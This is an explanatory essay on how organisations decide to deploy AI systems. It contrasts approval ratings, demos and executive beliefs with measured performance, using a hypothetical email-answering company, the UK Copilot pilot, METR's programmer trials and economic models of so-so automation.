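# When deployment decisions rest on impressions of AI rather than measured performance

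## Impressions and measured performance in a deployment decision

An organisation makes a deployment decision when it chooses to give an AI system real work. Such decisions include buying a system, extending one to more staff, cutting jobs because of it or, for the company that built it, releasing a model to the public. Decision-makers can rely on an impression of the system, formed from demonstrations, samples of output, ratings, reputation or their own sense that it helps them. Or they can rely on measured performance, meaning the system's results on the real task, checked against the right answers and compared with what would have happened without it. Measuring takes time and money, whereas decision-makers usually have an impression already.

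A hypothetical company receives 10,000 customer emails a month and is considering letting an AI system answer them. Its managers read a sample of the system's replies and approve 92%, but only 75% of the replies are correct.

The managers know their approval rate, the share of outputs that reviewers accept as good. This is useful because a system that wrote rude or garbled replies would not reach 92%. But the rate also depends on the reviewers, so the managers cannot calculate the share of correct replies from it. To measure that share, they need ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome, established by a check more reliable than a quick review. Here, somebody would have to open the customer's order, look up the refund policy and see whether the reply got both right.

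If the sample mirrors the whole, 25 of every 100 replies are wrong. Even if the managers approved all 75 correct replies, their other 17 approvals went to wrong ones. Their false approval rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept as good) is therefore at least 17 out of 25, or 68%. Reading more replies would only give a more precise estimate of the managers' approval rate, reducing the margin of error from about five percentage points either way with a sample of 100 to less than two with 1,000.

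Wrong replies that read well are unsurprising given how developers commonly train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that those people, or a second model imitating them, would rate highly. The managers' review tests replies in much the same way.

They also do not know how well their own staff answer email. The system would be worse than staff who get 90% right and better than staff who get 65% right, although this comparison does not account for how serious each error is.

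### The evidence organisations use

The best evidence on current practice concerns AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the people behind 86 systems in pilot or full use between April and November 2025. Only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or human staff, and another 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. Some 74% relied on people to check outputs, though only 31 respondents answered that question, and these checks ranged from specialists validating each result to ordinary users giving feedback. A specialist can check an answer against records to establish whether it is correct, but a user may judge only whether it seems plausible. The sample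 leaned towards the researchers' own networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as estimates for the whole industry. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports similar gaps in a smaller survey of 27 AI product companies, in which 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria.

Without such tests, people rely on whatever evidence they have, often a demonstration. A demonstration shows that a system can do a task at least once, on a case the seller picked, but not how often it fails or on what. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold as agents and then watched 31 people try two of them, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. Participants mostly finished the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple,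 and were impressed. However, they struggled with agents whose abilities did not match their expectations and with an overwhelming number of messages. The tools were from 2025, and the participants were new to agents. Nobody in the study did the same tasks without an agent, so it cannot show whether the agents helped.

A pilot is better, because staff try the tool on their own work, but the people who join may not be typical of all staff. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the UK's Department for Business and Trade, describes a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Excel. The department gave out 1,000 licences for the last three months of 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It asked licence holders to keep a diary of their use; 32% returned one that it could analyse, and 82% of those were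 volunteers. Volunteers were no more satisfied than the randomly chosen staff. This is only partly reassuring, because people who ignored the tool may also have ignored the diary.

In that pilot, 72% of users were satisfied or very satisfied, and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Satisfaction measures whether people like working with a tool, which a technical test can miss. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agent may pass every benchmark and still be abandoned by its intended users. But satisfaction doesn't measure whether the tool's output is correct. In the same diaries, 43% of respondents reported no false or misleading output during the whole pilot, a figure that doesn't distinguish people who encountered no errors from people who missed them.

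Scores on public tests, or benchmarks, come closer to measurement than impressions do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts them with the anecdotal method of asking a model a few questions and forming a view of its abilities. Anyone can rerun most benchmarks and check the result. Their weakness is construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, defines this as how far a score supports claims about what it is meant to represent.

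SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a public test in which agents fix real problems in open-source programs and automated checks decide whether each fix works. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that people who maintain such programs would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. The study covered 296 contributions, four maintainers and three projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, and the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR does not call this a hard limit on ability, because the agents had no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would. Scores can also be too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes coding tests that are too strict because they are tied to one particular solution.

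Benchmarks built from paid office work only partly show how well AI would do a job. Brand and Burnham (2026) looked at three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole job. In customer service, for example, a single message may concern a missing parcel, an old complaint and a change of address, which is not a self-contained task.

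Vendors often lead with a favourable figure that rests on the kinds of evidence described above. Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* reports that 20,000 UK government workers saved time with Copilot in every type of role. Werner (2025), in *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*, gives the average as 26 minutes a day. Microsoft states that the results are self-reported, so they measure how much time workers believe they saved. Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, an article on research at the Ada Lovelace Institute, notes that some productivity studies ask people how much time AI saved them without letting them answer that a task took longer. Buyers do not insist on much better evidence. In a survey reported by CFOtech US, 36% of respondents said independent validation helps build their trust in a supplier, while 46% named a transparent explanation of how the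 product works.

Most AI spending comes from fear of falling behind competitors, according to an IBM survey of executives covered in *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025). A rival's purchase shows that its managers believed in the product. They may have relied only on a demonstration and a satisfied pilot group, in which case copying them adds no evidence.

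### The comparison with what would have happened anyway

Even an accurate count of correct replies doesn't show what effect the email system had. If complaints fall in the month after the company switches it on, the busy season may have ended, or staff may have stopped logging complaints. To credit the system, the company has to estimate what would have happened that month without it.

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure an AI's effect on performance. Chance decides which workers or tasks get the AI, so on average the groups differ only in that respect, and a difference in results too large to be luck is the AI's effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran one with 500 people, some of whom had access to a leading model released in early 2025. Its report, *AI and the future of work*, says that those with the AI scored 25% higher for quality on average across four office-type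 tasks, with no significant difference in the time they took. The results varied by task. The AI group was 42% faster but no better at explaining information to others, and showed no improvement in either speed or quality on a planning task.

That was a laboratory experiment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that laboratory trials isolate the effect of AI under controlled conditions, while field trials in real workplaces better indicate what will happen in other workplaces. Both kinds guard against relying on people's sense that AI helped them, which can be badly wrong. In a trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

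Randomising does not correct for people and tasks that never enter the trial. When METR (2026) tried to repeat that experiment with newer tools, some programmers declined because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back certain tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost the cases where AI probably helped most, so its results probably understated the benefit, whereas a pilot full of volunteers tends to overstate it.

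### Time saved, quality and profit

Saying that an AI tool "works" can mean that a task takes less time, that the output is better, or that the firm produces more for what it spends. Any of these can be true without the others. The Department for Business and Trade watched a few staff do set tasks, with and without Copilot, and an analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results.

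| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy (1–5), with / without | Quality (1–5), with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Only eleven people took part across all four tasks, so one strong or weak participant could shift any of these figures, and the department treats them as a supplement to its diaries. Anyone timing the work would have recorded a saving of more than seven minutes on the slides, but the person who had to present them would have lost that time again.

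Time savings can also shrink before quality is considered. Staff estimated in their diaries that Copilot saved them 1.5 hours each time they generated images. That became a loss of half an hour after the Department for Business and Trade counted it as extra work when staff produced outputs nobody used or did tasks only because they had the tool. The same correction cut the estimated saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and the staff observed doing data analysis were slower with Copilot.

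The department found no robust evidence that saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. However, measuring productivity was not a main aim and the department collected little data on it, so the effect is closer to unknown than to zero. Some staff spent the saved time on work they considered more valuable. Others went to training sessions or took a lunchtime walk, which may be a good use of the time but will not show up in the organisation's financial results. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) explains that this pilot was part of the cross-government trial that produced the figure of 26 minutes a day.

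Larger studies leave the same gap. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) summarises a trial with more than 6,000 workers at sixty organisations in which Copilot users finished documents 12% faster. It adds that gains which depend on how people coordinate may come more slowly. For example, finishing a document an hour early doesn't get it to the client any sooner if it then waits three days for a signature. EconoTimes' *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps* covers a survey by HFS Research and the cloud company Rackspace. In it, 58% of respondents cited productivity gains from AI, 21% reported measurable revenue growth and 33% said that their main AI programme had met or exceeded its business case. These modest figures are, if anything, more believable because Rackspace has services to sell. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey from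 August (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), likewise found that organisations were still trying to capture more of the benefit that individual workers get from AI.

At the email company, the system would save staff time by drafting replies in seconds. Staff would then spend part of that time on customers who write again after getting wrong answers. The remaining time would raise profit only if the company paid for fewer hours or put the saved hours to use, and only if the resulting gain exceeded what it spent on licences and checking.

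### Deploying too early and holding back too long

An organisation that relies on impressions can deploy a system too early or too late. Deployment is premature if the system does not yet perform well enough on the task to justify using it, judged by what the organisation could have measured at the time. If an update next year raises the email system from 75% to 95% correct, that does not make launching it at 75% a better decision.

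The opposite mistake is to hold back a system that works. It attracts less notice because customers don't complain about better service they were never offered. Even sound evidence can lead to this mistake once it is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in which people compare an AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. At launch, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A manager who still relied on the launch figure would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about six, although the professional's work was still better on most projects.

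The slowdown among programmers probably no longer holds either. In METR's later experiment, which began in August 2025, programmers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them very weak evidence about the size of any gain. It still thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw figures suggest. A company that turned down an AI system because of a trial from early 2025 would need to repeat the comparison with a current model before it could say that its refusal rested on measured performance.

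## Why firms automate when the gain is small

A firm that wants to minimise its costs will automate a task as soon as a machine does it more cheaply than a person, even if the saving is only one cent. Managers have to act on what they believe the costs are, so an imagined saving can also lead them to automate.

### The task model

Economists often analyse this choice with the task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out in *Automation and New Tasks*. The model divides production into tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning and weaving the fibre, keeping the accounts and selling the result. Workers do some tasks, and capital such as machines and software does the rest. Automation means capital takes over a task that workers used to do.

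Automation affects the demand for labour in two ways. Workers lose the automated task, which is the displacement effect. But the firm produces more cheaply, so it can expand and needs more people for the tasks that workers still do, which is the productivity effect.

An industry's total wage bill equals its value added (roughly, its sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services) multiplied by the share that goes to workers. Suppose value added is $100 million and workers receive 60% of it, or $60 million. If automation cuts their share to 57%, value added has to grow by about 5.3% to keep total pay at $60 million. If it grows by only 1%, total pay falls to about $57.6 million, even though the industry has become more productive.

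The displacement effect depends on how many tasks workers lose, whereas the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces therefore displaces as many of them as a much cheaper one would, but creates much less demand for labour elsewhere. Small savings are more likely where wages are low. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this might be why automation appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce, than in the United States.

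Technology also creates new tasks for people, as computers did with programming and database design. In the same paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks increased it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks increased it by only 0.35%. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share that the prices of labour and capital could not explain, so their method would count anything else that reduced the labour share as automation.

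*Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of this research, explains that in the model, automation with a small saving lowers the real wages of the workers who lose tasks only if they also have trouble moving into other work. If they could move easily, all wages would rise.

### So-so automation

So-so automation displaces workers while lowering costs or raising productivity only slightly. In 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave the example of automated customer service, which had replaced human representatives even though people generally thought it was poor. That judgement was about the systems of the time, such as phone menus, and is weak evidence about current language models. Self-checkout is another of their examples. The shop pays for fewer cashiers, but the task is no more efficient because shoppers now do the scanning, as Dizikes (2020) explains in *Study finds stronger links between automation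 and inequality*.

In *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, Brown reports four reasons Acemoglu gives for why firms buy such technology. Some of the burden may fall on customers, who wait on the phone for somebody who can solve their problem. The firm may make a small gain and have no reason to count the harm to displaced workers. It may accept poor results now in the hope that the data it collects will put it ahead in ten years. Finally, its managers may have believed the hype about the technology.

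Acemoglu thinks hype was a critical part of Tesla's decision to fully automate its California assembly plant. Delays and malfunctions followed, and Elon Musk later admitted the decision was a mistake. Tesla is an extreme example, since so-so automation normally saves at least a little money.

Of these explanations, only hype requires managers to be wrong about the technology. A supermarket's managers may know exactly how little self-checkout saves and install it anyway. The long-term argument can also be sound, particularly for AI systems that are improving quickly. However, a company can collect much of the data without letting the system answer customers.

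### The break-even error rate

Suppose the email company from the previous section pays $3.00 for each email a member of staff answers and $0.20 for each one the AI answers. Staff get 4% of replies wrong, and each error that nobody catches costs the company $15 in refunds, further emails and lost business.

With staff, errors add an average of $0.60 per email (4% of $15), which brings the full cost to $3.60. The AI is $2.80 cheaper before errors, so it can make more of them and still break even. The break-even error rate is the staff's error rate plus the saving before errors divided by the cost of an error:

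4% + ($2.80 ÷ $15) ≈ 22.7%

The managers approved 92% of the sample replies, so they might believe that the AI gets 8% wrong. Its true error rate is 25%.

| AI error rate | Full cost per email | Saving per email | Change in the firm's total costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (believed) | $1.40 | $2.20 (61%) | 3.1% lower |
| 20% | $3.20 | $0.40 (11%) | 0.6% lower |
| 22.7% (break-even) | $3.60 | $0 | None |
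| 25% (true) | $3.95 | –$0.35 (–10%) | 0.5% higher |

The last column uses an approximation from Restrepo's review, in which a firm's productivity gain roughly equals the share of its costs that it automates multiplied by the proportional saving on those tasks. Email makes up 5% of the company's costs, including the cost of errors. The managers expect a gain of 5% × 61%, or about 3.1%, but automating email would make the company slightly less productive. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies the same rule to whole economies by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on them.

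An AI with a 20% error rate would be so-so automation. The company could replace everyone who answers its email and lower its total costs by little more than half a percent. It would still be right to do so if it cared only about profit. But at a 25% error rate, replacing them would lose the company money, and it would struggle to tell the two rates apart. If it checked 100 replies against ground truth, its estimate of the error rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

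The break-even rate also depends on costs the company may never have measured. If an uncaught error costs $30, the AI has to get fewer than 13.3% of replies wrong to save money. If an error costs $5, it can get up to 60% wrong and still save money, which is one reason a poor system can make sense for trivial requests. Lower wages also reduce the break-even rate, which drops to 9.3% when staff cost $1.00 per email and an error costs $15.

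### Visible wages and hidden errors

The company's accounts would make the AI look much better than it is. At 10,000 emails a month, the cost of answering them would fall from $30,000 in wages to $2,000 in AI charges, a saving of 93%. But the cost of errors would rise from $6,000 to $37,500, leaving the company $3,500 a month worse off. The accounts are unlikely to list the cost of errors separately, because refunds may come out of the sales budget and customers who leave seldom explain why.

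Self-checkout gave retailers a similar problem. Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, led a 2026 study of 39 retailers for the industry research group ECR Retail Loss. Store losses, which include theft and honest mistakes, rose by an average of 22% in the first year after retailers introduced self-checkout. Shoppers failed to scan an item in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, which cost retailers an average of €2.50 each time, or €25 to €120 per thousand transactions. The Grocer reported that losses were also 33% higher in stores with self-checkout than in those without, although stores with the machines may differ in other ways, such as being busier.

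Checks can miss most of these errors. In ECR Community's earlier study *Self-Checkout in Retail*, staff who rescanned only part of a shopper's basket found an error 2.88% of the time, whereas full rescans found errors in 43.4% of baskets. A retailer that relied on partial checks would have put the problem at about a fifteenth of its real size. Adrian Beck, who also studied these losses for ECR, found it "surprisingly difficult" to get reliable data on them, according to Fuels Market News' *New report reveals the extent of losses from self checkout*. He estimated that a retailer loses an extra 0.01% of its sales for every 1% of sales made through fixed self-checkout machines. A shop that took a quarter of its sales this way would lose an extra 0.25%, compared with typical grocery losses of about 0.67%.

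Self-checkout may still be profitable, because these figures leave out the wages it saves. The 2026 study also found that total losses were no higher than in 2018 and that shoppers now prefer to pay this way, according to the trade magazine Convenience Store. Retailers reduced some losses once they looked for them. One cut the number of people leaving without paying for anything by 28% after it installed exit gates. But the study still recommended better measurement of losses and stronger analysis of returns, according to Retail Customer Experience, although 54% of transactions in stores with self-checkout already went through the machines.

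### Why a profitable change can add little output

A company can measure its own saving correctly and still overstate what the economy gains. As Acemoglu told Dizikes (2026) in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." This can happen when workers earn rents, which are wages above what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a factory worker earns $27 an hour but could earn only $20 in another job, and a machine can do the factory work for $24. The factory saves $3 an hour by buying the machine. But the economy spends $24 an hour on the machine to free a worker who then produces $20 an hour elsewhere, so it loses $4 an hour.

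In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) estimate how much this mattered in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, ethnicity and immigrant status. To estimate how many tasks each group had lost to automation, they looked at the share of its workers who did routine work in industries where robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had reduced labour's share of income.

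They then looked for lost rents in two ways. First, they compared pay changes within each group. Groups that lost more tasks had lower pay growth at every pay level, but the effect was largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the group's own pay range. This fits the theory that firms targeted jobs that paid unusually well for workers of that kind. Second, they found that workers in the exposed groups had moved out of jobs that people rarely quit and jobs whose loss usually led to a large pay cut. Both methods pointed to substantial rents. The central estimate was that the automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers could get elsewhere.

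By one estimate, the direct savings from automation raised US productivity by 3% over 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60–90% of that, leaving a net gain of 0.3% to 1.3%.

The range of 60–90% is not a margin of error. It comes from assuming a wage premium of either 20% or 35%; with a premium of 50%, automation would have reduced productivity by about 0.5%. The result is just as sensitive to how much firms saved on each automated task. Acemoglu and Restrepo had an estimate of 30% for industrial robots and applied it to every industry and technology. In a simplified version of their model, the fraction of the gain that is lost equals

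premium ÷ [(1 + premium) × saving]

With a wage premium of 35% and a saving of 30%, the calculated loss is 86%, close to the full estimate of 90%. If firms had saved 60% on each task, the loss would be only 43%. The model also assumes that firms automated only routine tasks and that automation does not change wage premiums. The evidence that automation removed well-paid jobs is therefore stronger than the figure for lost productivity. Neither is direct evidence about generative AI, which could save more per task or replace workers who earn smaller wage premiums.

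Automation may also reduce output later by removing the jobs in which people learn. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which workers must do junior tasks before senior ones. Automating the junior tasks lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. Because people prefer money sooner, fewer enter these careers, and the economy ends up with fewer experienced workers. Long-run output falls if the machines are only just good enough for firms to adopt, but if they are much better, their direct benefits outweigh the loss.

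Asriyan and colleagues tested part of this with US Census data on robots and software. Industries that automated mainly junior tasks later had larger declines in employment. This supports their account of how workers respond, but it does not measure any loss of output.

### Competition as a safeguard

If a company automates badly, a rival with lower costs or better service should take its customers. Some evidence supports this. Dizikes's 2020 article describes research on French industry between 2010 and 2015, in which firms that were quick to adopt robots became more productive and hired more workers while their competitors shrank. Acemoglu also cites weak competition among US airlines as a reason they keep investing in phone menus that customers dislike, which implies that stronger competition would help.

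But competition rewards anything that lowers a firm's own costs, including so-so automation. If the email system had a 20% error rate, a company that refused to use it would have costs about 0.6% higher than its rivals'. A factory that kept its $27 worker would also be at a disadvantage against one that bought the $24 machine, even though the purchase reduced total output. The growth of successful firms is also weak evidence of a wider benefit. Restrepo's review notes that some of that growth is sales taken from other firms, and in the French research total employment fell.

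In the junior-task model, output falls even though every market is perfectly competitive. Asriyan and colleagues do not regard this as a market failure, because any policy that prevented the fall would hurt some people, including workers who are already senior when the machines arrive and who benefit from higher senior pay.

More competition could lead firms to automate more than they themselves would want. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that displaced workers are also customers. In its illustrative case, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, so a firm saves 70% of a wage on each task before the cost of integrating the AI. The displaced worker then spends less, so the industry loses sales worth 35% of a wage. A monopolist would bear that whole loss and take it into account. One of ten equal firms would bear only a tenth of it, or 3.5% of a wage.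 With a very large number of firms, each automates twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

This result is theoretical, and the example assumes that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products. That is true of hardly any industry, so the effect would usually be much smaller. The basic model also assumes that AI does each task as well as a person, so it describes firms that automate too much with a system that works, unlike the one the email company bought.

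Competition should eventually hurt the email company, because it bears the cost of its own mistake. However, a rival that kept its staff would have total costs only about 0.5% lower, which the email company could offset with a slightly cheaper office lease. A rival whose managers had read similar sample replies and bought the same system would have no advantage. Tesla's managers could see that their production line had stopped working properly, but wrong emails don't bring work to a halt. The company would learn of its mistake much sooner by checking 100 replies against its customer records, which would be enough to show that the error rate was far from 8%.

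## Believed and measured gains from AI at work

Executives cannot check their beliefs about AI's effect on a whole firm against records, because they cannot see what the firm would have sold without AI. Their estimates still matter because executives decide what the firm buys. Economists have now collected several thousand of these estimates.

### What executives report

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used standing survey panels, three of them run by central banks. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and do not pay them, which helps keep out the impostors that paid online surveys can attract.

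About 69% of the firms used AI, most commonly to generate text. Yet 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. On average, the same executives forecast that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Roughly half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. American executives were the most optimistic, forecasting a productivity gain of 2.25%.

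Executives who answered "no effect" could have missed a small gain. A firm's sales per employee might rise by 3% one year and fall by 2% the next because of prices, new contracts or the weather, and an executive would not notice that AI had added half a percent. The answers do make it unlikely that most firms had already made large gains. Light use may be part of the reason, since the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

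A second survey tried to put a number on the effect. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned 734 financial executives at American firms near the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed the firm's revenue, its employment and its output per worker, among other things. The first two answers give what the paper calls implied productivity growth:

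implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised revenue by 1% and cut employment by 0.5%, for example, implied productivity growth would be 1.5%. (The paper uses logarithms, which make almost no difference for changes this small.) By this formula, AI raised productivity by an average of 0.6% in 2025, and the executives' forecasts implied a further 1.8% in 2026.

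Executives gave higher figures when they estimated output per worker directly. They reported average gains for 2025 of about 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at firms with 500 or more employees. Both groups expected gains of about 3% for 2026.

Baslandze and colleagues call the direct answers perceived gains and contrast them with the implied ones, but both are executives' estimates rather than measurements. A finance department knows its total revenue, but its accounts don't show how much of it AI brought in, so the executives had to estimate that too. The implied figure, which is lower, may be the more careful estimate, because a claim about sales is easier to check against the accounts than a claim about output per worker.

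The answers were also coarse. Executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", and the researchers averaged the midpoints. If one firm in five chose a gain of 1 to 5% and the rest reported little or no change, the average would be about 0.6%. The survey is therefore compatible with the one by Yotzov and colleagues, in which most executives had noticed no change.

### The productivity J-curve

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the two figures probably reflects delay, as well as quality improvements that do not yet show up in revenue. Staff may finish tasks faster long before the firm sells more. They also spend working hours trying out tools, learning to use them and rearranging their work, which does not bring in revenue straight away.

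Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm's measured productivity stalls or falls while it makes these investments, most of which its accounts do not record as investment, and rises later when the investments pay off. Computing is the usual precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and in the late 1990s information technology drove a surge in productivity.

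The survey provides some support for this explanation. Firms that bought AI to develop products or reach customers had larger implied gains, and new products take time to sell. Buying AI to cut labour costs had no clear association with productivity. In all four sectors studied, the gains that executives reported directly for 2025 were also close to the implied gains for 2026, as they would be if revenue lagged by about a year. However, the 2026 figures were forecasts by the same executives, who would have given much the same answers if they had overestimated AI and assumed that sales would catch up.

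Typical spending was also low, given claims that firms were reorganising around AI. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. The time staff spend experimenting could cost far more, so researchers would need to count it.

If the gains are real and revenue is only lagging, actual revenue per employee should grow faster over the next few years at firms whose executives reported large gains in 2025 than at similar firms that reported none. If the executives were too optimistic, there should be no such difference. Operational records could provide an earlier answer, because work has to speed up before sales rise. A more productive accounts department, for example, should already be processing more invoices per hour. It would also suggest over-optimism if executives reported disappointing gains each year and moved the same forecast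 to the next one.

Comparisons of believed and measured gains have so far been inconclusive. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that management's optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity. This is evidence against that optimism only if the companies' AI investments have had enough time to raise productivity.

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) looked for the J-curve in company accounts from 2016 to 2025. To measure adoption without a survey, they took the passages about AI from firms' annual filings, in which American law prohibits materially false statements. A language model scored each firm from 1 (no adoption) to 5 (AI deeply embedded in the business). In 2025, 11% of firms scored 5 and another 10% scored 4.

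Profits did follow a J-shaped curve. Among technology firms, the average net profit margin was 14.4% at a score of 1, 12.4% at a score of 3 and 17.4% at a score of 5. But Yu and colleagues found no significant association between adoption and revenue per employee, their closest measure of productivity. They make no claim about cause, and firms with high margins can more easily afford to adopt AI. Profits can also rise without higher productivity, as in the example of the factory that replaced its $27 worker.

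AI has also had little visible effect on national statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a November paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that its effect on American productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup in growth to factors that probably predate the spread of generative AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements with investors, even though its effects are not clear in aggregate data. The researchers examined 490,000 earnings calls, according to Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026).

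### METR's 2025 trial

Individual tasks are easier to study than firms because researchers can randomise them. Becker and colleagues at METR did this between February and June 2025, in the trial where programmers believed AI had sped them up although it had slowed them down.

The trial had 16 programmers, who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that took about two hours each. They first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. If so, they could use any tool, or none if they thought AI would not help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

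Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers expected AI to cut a 100-minute task to 76 minutes. Afterward, they believed it had cut the time to 80 minutes, but the measured effect was an increase to 119. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even if the slowdown were only 2%, they would have overestimated AI's benefit by 22 percentage points.

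These programmers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, with forecasts that correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged the difference AI made. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so to judge that difference they had to imagine how the task they had just finished would have gone the other way.

Screen recordings show that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some also found that work took less effort with AI, which might have made it feel quicker, but the researchers could not establish how much this mattered.

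Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about when AI would help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complex, averaging more than a million lines of code. The AI's output was often unreliable, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors had. The evidence for each cause is tentative because it comes from small subsets of a small trial.

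The result has other limits. Programmers reported their own working times, although recordings provided a check on some of them. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that beginners, or people starting a new project, might well have gained from the same tools. The slowdown was also specific to the AI models of the time. The finding about beliefs depends less on the model, but it comes from 16 people. To METR's knowledge, no other study had surveyed and timed the same people using the same measure of productivity, so the usual gap between believed and measured gains is unknown.

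### The attempt to repeat it

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that could work through programming tasks largely on their own. It recruited 57 programmers, including ten from the first trial, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Programmers | Estimated effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
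|---|---|---|
| Ten from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero. The estimates are also unreliable and probably too low, because the trial lost the programmers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. One programmer avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

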